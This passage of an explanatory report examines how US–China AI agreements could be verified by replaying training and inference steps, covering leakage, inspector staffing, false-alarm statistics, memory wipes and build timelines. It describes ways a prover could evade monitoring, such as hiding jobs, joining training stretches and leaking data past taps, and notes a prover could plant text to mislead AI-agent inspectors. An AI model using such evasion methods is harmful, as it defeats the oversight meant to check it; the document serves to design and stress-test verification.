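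The agreed results can also leak information. A malicious verifier's cluster could deliberately give a wrong answer, which would block the release of a verdict and so signal one bit. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. At one fault a day, leaking the recipe would take about 219 years. But a single bit could still answer a question that a rival cares about, such as whether a run used a particular optimizer.

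### Whose machine replays the step

How much a replay exposes depends on who controls the machine that performs it, and so does how much the verifier learns.

| Who controls the replay machine | What the prover exposes | What a match tells the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Weights, data and recipe, to a large machine that the prover does not trust | A trusted machine repeated the step and got the recorded result |
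| Prover | Hashes, file sizes and running time | Very little, since the machine could return a stored answer |
| Verifier's small controller, directing ordinary AI chips | Weights, data and recipe, but to a much simpler trusted device | The chips did the computation, unless they already held the answer |

Replay on the prover's own machine appeals to developers because no new party handles their secrets. But the prover already has the recorded result, so its machine could hash the stored copy and skip the computation. A verifier could still learn something from the size of each replay's input. A chatbot request needs at most a few megabytes of input besides the model, whereas a training step in the worked example starts from a 15-terabyte training state. A strict limit on input size might therefore help show that certain chips do only inference, but it would not show whether a declared training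 run used the declared data.

In the compromise described earlier, the verifier's small controller withholds the recorded result from the chips that recompute it. This is vulnerable to a cheater who has joined two unrelated stretches of training, because the cheater needs to fake only one segment. That segment's result would take up 15 terabytes, which could fit on a few drives hidden in the replay machine, and the machine could recognise the segment from its starting state. To prevent this, the verifier would have to choose the chips itself, remove the drives and wipe the memory before each replay. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of servers takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for drives.

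To learn what went into a training run, the verifier needs a device it trusts to handle the recipe, unless zero-knowledge proofs become practical for frontier training.

### What a joint test would have to show

Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. The smallest useful setup, with one inference server, one gateway and one verification server, would test the hashing and the cross-checks. It couldn't test the recording of training, which needs several servers connected by fibre because a single server exchanges no gradients with others. The team could use Open-1B, whose steps repeat exactly, so a mismatch would indicate faulty equipment rather than rounding.

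One team would play the prover, running the declared training while sometimes hiding a second job on the same servers. The other team would try to find that job from the sampled links. The exercise would measure the smallest hidden job that the other team can reliably find. The prover's team should also try to send data past the taps, to test MIRI's estimate of a few kilobits per second on real hardware.

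To test secrecy, the verifier's team would build a malicious replay cluster. The organisers would put a random string of 80,000 bits among the training settings to stand in for the recipe, and the verifier's team would try to recover it from outside the room. Guessing gets about half the bits right, so a score clearly above half would reveal a leak and show its size. The test should also include a cluster that deliberately passes every check, to see whether the comparison exposes it, and a count of how often honest clusters disagree. The teams would then swap roles, since each country would be a prover at home and a verifier abroad.

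If the verifier's team failed to recover the string, an intelligence agency might still know a method that works. But the test would give developers a measurement of leakage to weigh against the value of their recipes, and the two governments could set a limit on leakage per audit. If the team recovered most of the string, replay in such a room would be safe only for training runs whose recipes the developer had already published.

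## Who could inspect, and what would a failed check prove?

Even a well-tested auditing room needs people who can run it for years and decide what to do when a replay does not match the recorded training run. Few people have the skills, and most of them work for the companies they would be inspecting. A mismatch would be weak evidence of cheating unless honest runs almost never produce one, and nobody has published how often mismatches occur in honest runs at frontier scale.

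### What an inspector has to understand

Someone who only watches a replay start and finish needs little training. Installing the system and explaining a mismatch take much more.

| Subject | Question it helps to answer | Where most of the experts work |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Does the declaration cover every step, including restarts and changes made midway? | AI developers |
| Numerical libraries | Could another software version or order of addition explain the mismatch? | Chipmakers and developers |
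| Cluster hardware | Does the site contain only the declared chips, cables and drives? Did a faulty chip cause the error? | Cloud companies and chipmakers |
| Concealment | How would someone hide a second job or invent a record? | Intelligence agencies and security firms |

Few people know more than one of these subjects well, so each site would need a team. A public inspectorate would have to compete with AI companies to hire the first three kinds of expert. In an agreement between rivals, the other side would also have to accept them.

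Ordinary site visits are easier to staff. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data centre would be very unlikely to learn anything sensitive, because the layout, the hardware and its connections are what the inspector came to see. They would use visits to check the hardware at the start, recheck parts of it after maintenance or a challenge, and make random checks that only someone on site can do. Explaining a failed replay is more intrusive, since the expert may have to read the code, the settings and some of the data.

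### Inspectorates that exist today

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest existing model. It has about 350 inspectors among about 2,500 employees, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. The IAEA reported more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per site, using the 2024 site count.

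Inspecting AI chips could take far more time per site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations and would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Suppose an agreement kept two inspectors on duty day and night at each of 50 large sites. Covering one post for a 168-hour week takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so the sites would need about 500 inspectors. That number would fall sharply if cameras and seals replaced some of them.

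*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026. That is about €490,000 per inspector, including laboratories, analysts and equipment. At that rate, 500 AI inspectors would cost around €245 million a year, and engineers from AI companies might cost more than nuclear inspectors.

An AI inspectorate could also face the IAEA's funding problems. The IAEA's member states held its whole regular budget at the previous year's €442.1 million, rejecting a proposal to raise it in line with prices. Members had not paid €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of what they owed for the year, according to an EU statement on the agency's accounts. An AI inspectorate on a frozen budget would fall behind quickly if the number of monitored chips kept growing.

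National AI institutes could supply some of the expertise. The best known, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test AI models for their governments. The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the 23 recommendations mentioned earlier, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. That sum would have to pay for all of CAISI's work, yet it is less than half of what the IAEA spends on verification alone.

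Testing a finished model also takes different skills from working out why the result of a replayed training step differs from the original in its last digits. The same think tank recommends that CAISI help lead a consortium with industry to build verification prototypes and shared test hardware. Such a consortium could also train inspectors, who could practise on open models without seeing anyone's secrets. The think tank also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop verification skills together, which would give Britain's institute a natural role.

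### Automation, borrowed engineers and AI inspectors

Automating the routine work could reduce the number of experts needed. Cankaya's design aims to remove manual inspection where possible, to protect secrets and because the system would screen millions of computations a day. A technician could load the sampled records, and specialists would write and approve the software beforehand.

However, the specialists would have to update that software whenever a developer changed its training code or libraries. Harack and colleagues note that a verifier may trust a purely automated test somewhat less than a person who can use the same tools and also investigate anything odd. Automation therefore reduces the staff needed to confirm matches, but does little to reduce the work of investigating mismatches.

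Developers could lend their own engineers, who already know how large runs fail. This would be the quickest way to get skilled inspectors, but the engineers would remember any competitor's recipe they read. Harack and colleagues suggest barring assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years after they see sensitive material. In the most extreme cases, assessors might live and work in isolation for years. Few engineers in a fast-moving field would accept either condition, and those who did would lose touch with current practice.

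Borrowed staff would also have divided loyalties. An engineer might excuse a mistake that their own employer often makes, or exaggerate a rival's. Mixed teams would reduce this risk. Developers could also lend people only to build the tools and to train inspectors using open models. This would avoid most of the secrecy problem but leave the inspectorate short of experts when a real check failed.

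The third possibility is to use AI agents as inspectors. These language models would read code, data and logs inside the auditing room and look for signs of forbidden work. They could examine far more material than a person could, and the prover could wipe the machines afterwards. They would be most useful for questions that replay cannot answer, such as whether a training set contains instructions for cyberattacks.

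Readers of Cankaya's overview objected that agents would flag too many honest computations. An agent that misjudged one honest record in 100 would raise 150 false flags in 15,000 checks, and verifiers might learn to ignore them. A prover could also practise deceiving a copy of the agent, or plant text in its own data to mislead the agent. Two agents from different countries may judge the same file differently, but Cankaya's design releases a result only when the clusters agree.

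Governments might also be unable to trust the agents. The Institute for Progress sees recent security incidents as evidence that companies already have trouble monitoring and controlling their new models. An agent that both sides had tested could still help by choosing which records to replay. A bad choice would only waste computing time, whereas a mistaken flag that led straight to an accusation would do much more harm.

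### Why an honest run can fail

The engineers' examples of innocent failure fall into a few groups, each of which leaves somewhat different evidence. The table assumes that the verifier requires an exact match and has three independent clusters, as in Cankaya's design.

| Cause | What the auditors would see | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in a replay machine | The clusters disagree with each other | A second replay matches the record |
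| Wrong software version | Many segments fail, usually by small amounts | A replay with the version used in the run |
| Missing record, such as the order of the data | The replay cannot start, or ends far from the record | Finding the record, if it still exists |
| Hardware fault during the original run | The clusters agree with each other but not with the record, while neighbouring segments match | Testing the chip, if the fault recurs |
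| Two separate stretches of training joined together | The same as for a hardware fault | Comparing how well trained the recorded and replayed models are |

The last two rows are the difficult ones. A cosmic ray may flip a bit once and leave the chip undamaged, so testing the chip afterward would find no fault. The *Verde* method of tracing a dispute to one operation would not help, because it relies on rerunning the job, and a rerun would not reproduce a chance fault.

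If the bit flip changed a stored weight after the final update, the recorded and replayed states would differ in a single bit, and most people would accept that as an accident. A flip earlier in the step would affect the gradient and so could change almost every weight. Auditors could in principle try each possible flip until one reproduced the record, but a 15-terabyte training state has 1.2 × 10^14 bits, and they would have to replay the step for each attempt.

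The size of the change is more useful. In the earlier example, a prover hid 50,000 steps by joining the two ends of the remaining run. The recorded model would then predict text much better than the replayed one, which would have had only one step of training past the join. A random fault is very unlikely to improve a model that much, so the auditors could compare the two models' errors on the same test text. This would expose a large block of hidden training but might miss a single step on forbidden data, which could change the model's predictions no more than a fault would.

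### What one alarm is worth

Suppose a verifier carries out 50 audits a year of 300 checks each, or 15,000 checks, and one check in 10,000 fails even when the prover is honest. An honest prover will then have an average of 1.5 false alarms a year. The chance of having none is 0.9999^15,000, or 22%, so the chance of at least one is 78%.

What the verifier can conclude from an alarm depends on how likely cheating was beforehand. Suppose the verifier puts the chance of cheating in a given year at 5%, and cheating always triggers an alarm. Out of 1,000 such years, the prover cheats in 50, and all 50 produce alarms. It is honest in the other 950, but about 738 of those produce alarms too. Only 50 of the 788 years with an alarm involve cheating, so an alarm raises the verifier's estimate from 5% to about 6%.

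Even that figure makes the method look better than it is. If a prover joined two stretches at a one-step segment, the verifier had only a 0.3% chance of drawing that segment. If this is the kind of cheating the verifier fears, the probability of cheating stays at almost exactly 5% after an alarm.

A government is unlikely to impose heavy penalties over evidence that leaves a 94% chance that the prover is innocent. The prover knows this, so the threat of exposure is a weaker deterrent.

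### Repeat tests and tolerated faults

A second replay helps if the first failure came from the auditing equipment, but not if the fault lies in the original record, because every correct replay will disagree with that record in the same way. The value of a second replay therefore depends on how many false failures it eliminates. In the table, the other assumptions are unchanged, and an alarm counts as serious only if the second replay also fails.

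| False failures that disappear on a second replay | Lasting false alarms per year | Honest years with a lasting alarm | Chance of cheating after a lasting alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 78% | 6% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 14% | 27% |
| 99% | 0.015 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 99.99% | 0.00015 | 0.015% | 99.7% |

The last row would apply if all failures were independent accidents in the replay machines, because only one in 10,000 would then fail again. Faults in the original run would move the result towards the top of the table. So the same false-failure rate can make an alarm nearly worthless or nearly conclusive, depending on where the faults occur.

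The parties could also agree that up to four failures a year would lead only to a technical report, and that a fifth would start a formal investigation. With an average of 1.5 false alarms a year, an honest prover would reach five in about 1.9% of years. A prover that misreported 0.1% of its records would also have about 15 real failures a year and would almost always reach five. If the verifier initially saw a 5% chance that the prover was misreporting at that rate, reaching five failures would raise it to about 74%.

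A commenter on Cankaya's overview, who also doubted that training could repeat exactly, argued that instead of avoiding the verifier's samples, a cheater could then keep its failures within the normal range and let the verifier learn from false alarms to dismiss anomalies. The commenter added that the false-alarm rate comes from the detector itself, so a better procedure for handling alarms cannot remove the limit this rate sets.

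The commenter is partly right. If a prover misreported one record in 15,000, it would have one real failure a year on average and would reach the limit of five only 11% of the time. Spread evenly over a run of 100,000 steps, that rate allows about seven false steps, which is probably too few to matter. But a join between two stretches of training also takes up only one record, and it can hide half a training run. So even when the number of failures is below the limit, the parties should tolerate each one only after checking that the recorded model is no better trained than the replayed one.

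A prover might also try to win a larger failure allowance by using unreliable chips or keeping poor records while the parties measure the normal failure rate. The parties could guard against this by measuring the rate on test runs that both sides operate. They could also require 300 extra checks of a run for each lasting failure in it. An honest prover with 1.5 failures a year would face about 450 extra checks, or 3% more, and a prover with a noisier system would face more checks.

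### Who decides, and what happens next

Someone has to decide when a failed check counts as a violation rather than a technical problem. At the IAEA, staff gather the evidence and a Board of member states votes on whether a country has broken its obligations. Scher and colleagues would put their agreement under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, and would support each country's own efforts to check the other. With only those two members, the accused government could block any finding that needed both votes, and either government could declare a violation at will if a finding needed only one.

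Technical questions could go first to a panel that includes experts from a third country, as a third party controls one of the clusters in Cankaya's auditing room. The panel could say whether the mismatch persists and which causes it has ruled out, but governments would still decide how to respond.

The agreement should also specify what the verifier may see after a failure. Access could begin with a second replay and then extend to neighbouring segments, since an innocent fault usually affects only one segment. The prover would have to keep the neighbouring segments' records until the first replay finished, which under the daily audits described earlier would add at most 15 petabytes to its storage.

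Next, the prover could hand over its fault logs, the archived software and any suspect chip. If none of this explained the mismatch, people would have to look at the material. Harack and colleagues describe a closed facility in which assessors examine the data the prover agrees to show and send out one bit per judgement, compliant or not. The last step would be a challenge inspection of the whole site.

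Under this sequence, each failed check gives the verifier more access, so the verifier has a reason to want failures. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could misuse challenge inspections to visit places for reasons unrelated to the agreement. A malicious cluster could create a similar pretext by reporting a mismatch that never occurred. The verifier should therefore gain access only when the prover's cluster and the third party's cluster also find the mismatch.

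A prover's refusal is not proof of guilt either. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him. After the 2003 invasion, searchers found no stockpiles of the weapons his government was accused of hiding. Conversely, a state may have secret intelligence that would prove a violation but withhold it to avoid revealing how it got the information.

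### When nobody resolves the anomaly

Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows how long a finding can go unexplained. The IAEA (2025) traces the open questions to evaluations it made in 2019. They concern undeclared nuclear material at three places, which the agency believes belonged to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s (Nonpro Archive, 2025). Nonpro Archive lists the cleaning of sites and the withdrawal of experienced inspectors among the obstacles to verification. An AI inspectorate would be especially vulnerable to losing experienced inspectors, since only a handful might understand a given developer's software.

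In a 2025 statement published by the IAEA, its Director General said the agency could not give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve the outstanding issues. In June of that year, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. According to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025), Iran then stopped supplying required design information and helping inspectors reach declared sites. Israeli and American air strikes also hit Iran that month, so the finding alone may not explain the loss of access. Either way, inspectors had less information and access after the finding than before it.

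The agency at least had physical traces that other laboratories could measure. A failed replay leaves two sets of numbers that differ, and possibly no evidence of why. An AI agreement would therefore need a deadline for each stage of an inquiry and a set consequence for missing it. The consequence could be mild at first, such as ten times as many checks for the following year. Governments would then not have to choose between making an accusation they cannot prove and agreeing to ignore the anomaly.

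People can also respond badly to a warning. In several of the disasters the AI Futures Project imagined for *Plan A*, the monitoring works, but regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee or leaders explain the warning away. Fixed deadlines and automatic increases in checking would leave less room for such failures.

### Measuring the false-alarm rate

Open-1B, Gensyn's small repeatable model, could provide the first part of the data. Gensyn published checkpoints throughout the run, so separate machines could replay different stretches at the same time. At about 15 minutes per step, 100 H100 chips could replay the whole run in under nine days. If none of the almost 81,000 honest checks failed, there would be 95% confidence that the false-failure rate is below about 1 in 27,000.

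This would mainly test the software. Training Open-1B took about 34,000 chip-hours on 48 chips, while one step of the frontier run in the earlier example takes about 3,500. Hardware faults therefore had only about as much chance to occur in the whole Open-1B run as in ten frontier steps.

To keep hardware faults in the original run below 1 step in 10,000, silent errors that affect the result would have to occur less than once in 35 million chip-hours, or about 4,000 years of work for a single chip. Developers could measure the rate by regularly giving their chips computations with known answers and counting the wrong results. A fleet of 145,000 chips would run for 35 million chip-hours in ten days, but the tests would use only a small part of that time, so measuring the rate would take months. Developers would also need to publish how often a repeated test gives the same wrong answer, which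 distinguishes defective chips from temporary faults.

Finally, engineers could plant faults and cheating in test runs and ask investigators from both countries to tell the two apart. Some runs would contain a flipped bit, an undeclared software update or a lost record, and others would contain joined stretches of training or forbidden data. The investigators would not know how many of each to expect. The results would show how often they mistake faults for cheating, and the reverse. Showing that they miss fewer than 1 in 100 cases of cheating would take about 300 planted cases, all correctly identified.

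## How long would the infrastructure take to build?

Most of the recorders, rooms and software that a working inspectorate would need do not exist yet. Published estimates of how long they would take to build range from one to eight years. The estimates differ mainly because the short ones cover devices that engineers could add to existing data centres, chiefly to check inference, while the long ones cover new chips. Replaying a frontier training run would need several of these pieces at once, and none of the estimates covers replay alone.

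### New chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Billing records and power readings are in the top level because data centres already collect them. Chips that count their own operations are in the third level, for mechanisms that are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari adopts an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop this function, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the chips to be in use. The total is five and a half to eight years.

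Adding the security function to a chip takes time because engineers have to design it, defend it against attack and fit it into a product generation. The function would take up little of the chip. In one design that Ansari describes, each security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 copies would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or half a percent.

The estimate is also for counting operations, whereas Shavit's logging has to copy and hash the model's weights during training. That logging would run in firmware, so it might reach some recent chips as an update. Ansari discusses a similar shortcut for counting, which would reuse the performance counters already in the H100. He rates it the weakest option against a determined adversary, because Nvidia built those counters for debugging and anyone who can use the firmware interface can access them. A hurried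 logging update could have the same weakness.

The four years for deployment depend on how fast new chips outnumber old ones. Suppose every new chip has the function and the world's total computing capacity multiplies by g each year. After t years, the old chips' share of capacity is

1 / g^t.

Old chips would still provide about 6% of total capacity after four years if capacity doubled every year, and 26% if it grew by 40% a year. The more an agreement slowed data-centre construction, the longer the old chips would matter. A few percent of the world's capacity could still be enough for a frontier run, so a verifier would need some other way to monitor those chips.

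Ansari also argues against starting late, because governments can put controls into chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. He thinks this period may last about as long as the development would take.

### Devices added to existing data centres

Cankaya designed his system to be "quickly retrofittable to existing data centers", which rules out waiting for new chips. Astral Codex Ten estimates that *Plan A*'s monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. The blog's author supports the work and has recommended grants to groups doing it. His estimate does not include installing the technology everywhere, which would come afterwards.

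*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute to test whether such devices withstand attack. Lucid is fitting monitors to two servers with eight H100 chips each. The monitors should support claims about where the chips are, what jobs they ran and which model they loaded. The institute's own attackers write the test plan, which Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be public even if the monitors fail.

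Lucid concedes that sixteen chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips. It expects the hardest parts to be handling the number of devices in the data path and proving that each is properly installed.

Installation time depends on the number of devices, as an example with invented figures shows. The run in the earlier worked example used about 145,000 chips, or roughly 18,000 servers of eight. If a team needs two hours to fit and check the devices in one server, 50 teams working eight hours a day would take about 90 working days. If the monitors instead enclose units of 256 chips, as they can for inference, there are only about 565 units. At one day per unit, the same teams would finish in under 12 working days. Training would probably need server-by-server installation or something close to it, because so much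 data passes between units.

### Amodo's assessment

Amodo Design, the firm building the replay pilot on a rack of H200 chips, published a status report that divides *Plan A*'s approach into 17 engineering tasks and grades the progress of each. Lucid Computing summarises the report, as does *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the same plan. Between them they give individual grades for 12 of the tasks. (*Fides* also gives a total for each grade, but its totals add up to 18.)

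| Amodo's grade | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Active | Methods for replaying inference; ways to cope with inference that does not repeat exactly |
| Not on track | Securing the replay servers; reporting results; proving that taps are correctly installed; physical security and audits; devices that detect hidden signals |
| Not started | Attacking the replay system to find its weaknesses; new kinds of tap and limits on bandwidth; an inference software stack that repeats exactly; repeatable network traffic |
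| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

Progress has come mostly in algorithms, and the tasks needed to turn an algorithm into a guarded installation lag behind. *Fides*, for example, addresses seven of these tasks in software but leaves out six that are purely physical. In its simulation, a prover hid a training step among inference jobs. One audit period had about a 46% chance of exposing the step, and ten periods together had more than a 99.7% chance. However, the simulation used synthetic records and assumed that the tap had captured everything.

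Cankaya's experiments repeated inference exactly with ordinary software, which makes one grade look inconsistent. But they showed only that existing programs give the same results under fixed conditions. A treaty would need a version of the software that engineers maintain, auditors can archive, and both governments accept.

Amodo builds these tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Poor grades support its case for more funding but could also discourage a government that wants a finished product, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Lucid, which repeats the grades, is in the same business. Amodo's measurements are better evidence than its grades, and the clearest ones concern memory wipes.

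A memory wipe is meant to stop a server from carrying any data, such as a partly trained model, over from one period to the next. The verifier sends a short random key, and the server must fill its entire memory with values calculated from that key. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations, and the server must answer within about a millisecond. If it had kept other data in those locations, it could not recalculate the missing values in time.

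Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates, from tests on H200 chips, that wiping the working memory of one tray in Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours for a GB200 system. In the test, the disk wrote at its advertised speed for about 12 gigabytes, then slowed sharply, and filling one terabyte took an hour and 35 minutes. Amodo plans to try writing to several disks at once, wiping only part of the system each time, and moving storage out of the trays.

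These times are far from what inference checks may require. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* names three conditions and argues that a scheme must meet at least one of them to slow training substantially:

- the verifier can account for more than 95% of the computation;
- servers wipe their memory every few minutes;
- replay cuts the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01%.

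Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them. If wiping a tray takes 43 minutes and can use at most 5% of its time, the tray could be wiped only once every 14 hours.

Even a scheme that met the first condition would slow a hidden run rather than stop it. A prover that hid 5% of a fleet of 200,000 chips would have 10,000 hidden chips. The example run, which takes 100 days on 145,000 chips, would take about four years on 10,000.

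### What training replay adds

Replaying training needs everything above and two further things, repeatable training software and much larger auditing rooms.

Developers can start work on the software before there is a treaty. DeepSeek already trains deterministically to find faults, and Gensyn demonstrated exact replay on 48 chips with Open-1B. Each frontier developer would still need to find and replace the routines in its own code whose results vary between runs, and keep checking as the code changes. Preparing the software for the slowdown test proposed earlier could take months, though the test itself would be short.

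The auditing rooms are a bigger step. Cankaya's inference design might fill three racks. The daily replay in the worked example needs a cluster of 1,000 chips, so a room with three such clusters would hold 3,000 chips, which fill about 42 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. That is a small data centre, and it would need a kind of shielding that nobody has yet prototyped. Each government could buy its own chips within an ordinary procurement cycle, but neither can build a room inside the other's data centre without permission.

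### Why proponents now start with inference

In reply to his critics, Cankaya suggested starting with inference, relying on audits of finished models in the meantime, and adding training replay when it was ready. The AI Futures Project's follow-up to its *Plan A* scenario, a list of research suggestions published a day later, also puts checks for inference-only data centres first among its verification projects. According to the list, some of this work is already under way.

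The order makes engineering sense. Inference checks take little computing and need no stored training states, and an audit of a finished model needs only access to the model, not a record of its training run. An audit can show that a model passed certain tests, and replaying a sample of answers can then show that the data centre is serving that model.

Starting this way concedes the engineers' main point, that nobody can yet verify frontier training by replay. It also limits what a first agreement could contain. Inference checks can enforce a rule that certain chips do no training, but not a cap on the computation in a permitted run, a ban on certain data or a limit on reinforcement learning, because those rules require looking inside a training run. An early agreement would therefore resemble a halt on training at the monitored sites. Any training that the parties allowed would have to take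 place elsewhere and be checked with weaker evidence, such as chip-hours and power use.

Audits of finished models fill only part of the gap. They happen after training ends, they cannot show how much computation the model took, and a developer could hand over a weaker model and keep a stronger one. Inference-only chips also pose a risk, since a monitored site could generate attempts for reinforcement learning and send them to a small hidden site that does the training. The verifier would have to check where the answers go as well as which model produced them.

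Proponents do not accept that the later step, verifying training, is impossible. The shielded rooms, the cross-checks between clusters and the experience of running both would carry over, but the recorders for traffic between units would mostly be new.

### Set against the pace of AI

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing. The table shows when each piece of the infrastructure would be ready if serious work began in January 2027.

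| Piece | Published estimate | Ready | Before 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan A*'s monitoring technology (Astral Codex Ten) | 1–2 years | 2028 to early 2029 | Yes, if installation is quick |
| Monitors tested by independent attackers on 16 chips (Lucid Computing) | 18 months | Mid-2028 | Yes, at small scale |
| Verification of rules on data-centre computing (Harack and colleagues) | About 5 years | Early 2032 | No |
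| Chips that count their own operations, in wide use (Ansari) | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to end of 2034 | No |

The 2030 date comes from a group whose plan focuses on the danger of fast progress. If superintelligence came ten years later, everything in the table would be ready in time, and governments could wait for well-tested chips before relying on replay. The preference for add-on devices therefore depends partly on expecting AI to advance quickly. However, preparing for the early date would at worst waste money, while waiting could leave a government with nothing ready when it was needed.

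Training runs are also growing, so an auditing room designed for today's runs would probably be too small by the time it opened. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. If that continued for the two years a first monitoring system might take, runs would be 16 times as large. Assuming the number of steps stayed the same, each replayed step would grow by the same factor, and the 1,000-chip clusters would need 16,000 chips of the same speed. New chips would take at least five and a half years, and at the same rate runs would grow about 2,000-fold in that time. Faster chips would offset part of this growth, and shortages of money or power might stop the trend.

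Incomplete monitoring could also allow more time to build the slower parts of the infrastructure. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that cutting the computing power available for AI research to a tenth would make the final burst of progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If inference-only checks kept nine-tenths of that computing power out of research, progress that would otherwise take six months would take three years (21 months to four years across the interval). That might be long enough to make training replay work. The group says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

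### Which steps can run side by side

The timeline below assumes that work starts in January 2027, that the two governments take two years to sign an agreement, and that installing the inference monitors takes six months.

| Step | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 onwards | Waits on an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference monitors | Pilots and attacks | Final design, manufacture | Installation, then use | Use | Use | Only installation |
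| Audits of finished models | Each country audits at home | Same | Foreign auditors take part | Same | Same | Only foreign auditors |
| Repeatable training software | Tests on thousands of chips | Developers adapt their code | Archiving of agreed versions | Use | Use | No |
| Rooms for replaying training | Prototype with open models | Joint tests | Construction | First audits | Routine audits | Construction abroad |
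| Functions built into chips | Design | Design, first chips at the earliest | Design or early sales | Same | Spread until 2032–34 | Probably, or a domestic law |

Inference monitors would be running by mid-2029 if engineers developed them during the negotiations. If the engineers waited for a signed agreement before starting the two years of development, the monitors would not be running until mid-2031, after the AI Futures Project's date for superintelligence. Starting development early would save more time than speeding up work on any single device is likely to.

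The two tracks also affect each other. In the online version of his overview, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya argues that the rules negotiators consider will depend largely on whether anyone can verify them. Officials in the current US–China talks have not publicly discussed replay, and they have little reason to while no tested system exists. A prototype might therefore prompt negotiations on an agreement verified by replay.

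Nuclear arms control offers examples of both kinds of work. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites. One government could run a programme like Vela for AI without anyone else's consent. A joint experiment would need a political decision, but a much smaller one than a treaty.

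### Money and milestones

Money would speed up the tasks that lack people and equipment, including most of those Amodo grades as not started or not on track. It would help less with new chips, because a design cycle has a minimum length and old chips stay in use for years. Cankaya has asked people with backgrounds in networking, hardware, security or business to help develop taps. Harack and colleagues argue that research and government policy now can make later agreements easier to reach by reducing their cost and the security worries they raise.

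Companies and governments could help at almost no cost by saying which claims they most want verified. Amodo has asked them to do so because some tools can check only one kind of claim. If they decided that inference-only checks should come first, engineers would know to work on wipes and taps around small units and leave the heavy traffic between units until later.

A few results would show within about two years whether the short estimates are realistic:

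- *A wipe in minutes.* Amodo or another team clears a whole server, disks included, in under five minutes, or shows that a data centre can run inference on servers without disks.
- *A published attack on replay.* A team that did not build the system spends several months trying to get forbidden work past it, and reports every success.
- *A thousand live chips.* Engineers fit monitors to a working cluster of that size and record how long each server takes, which would replace the invented two hours in the calculation above.
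- *A repeated training step.* A frontier developer repeats a few hundred steps on several thousand chips, and a separate team replays some of them from the archive.
- *A joint room.* American and Chinese engineers replay an open model's training together and measure what leaks out.

Private groups could reach the first three with grants. The fourth needs a frontier developer to lend its chips for about a day and its engineers for longer, and the fifth needs permission from two governments. If the first three have not happened by the end of 2028, the estimate of one to two years will have been wrong. A government planning for 2030 would then need to consider cruder measures, such as disconnecting the links that training needs between groups of chips.
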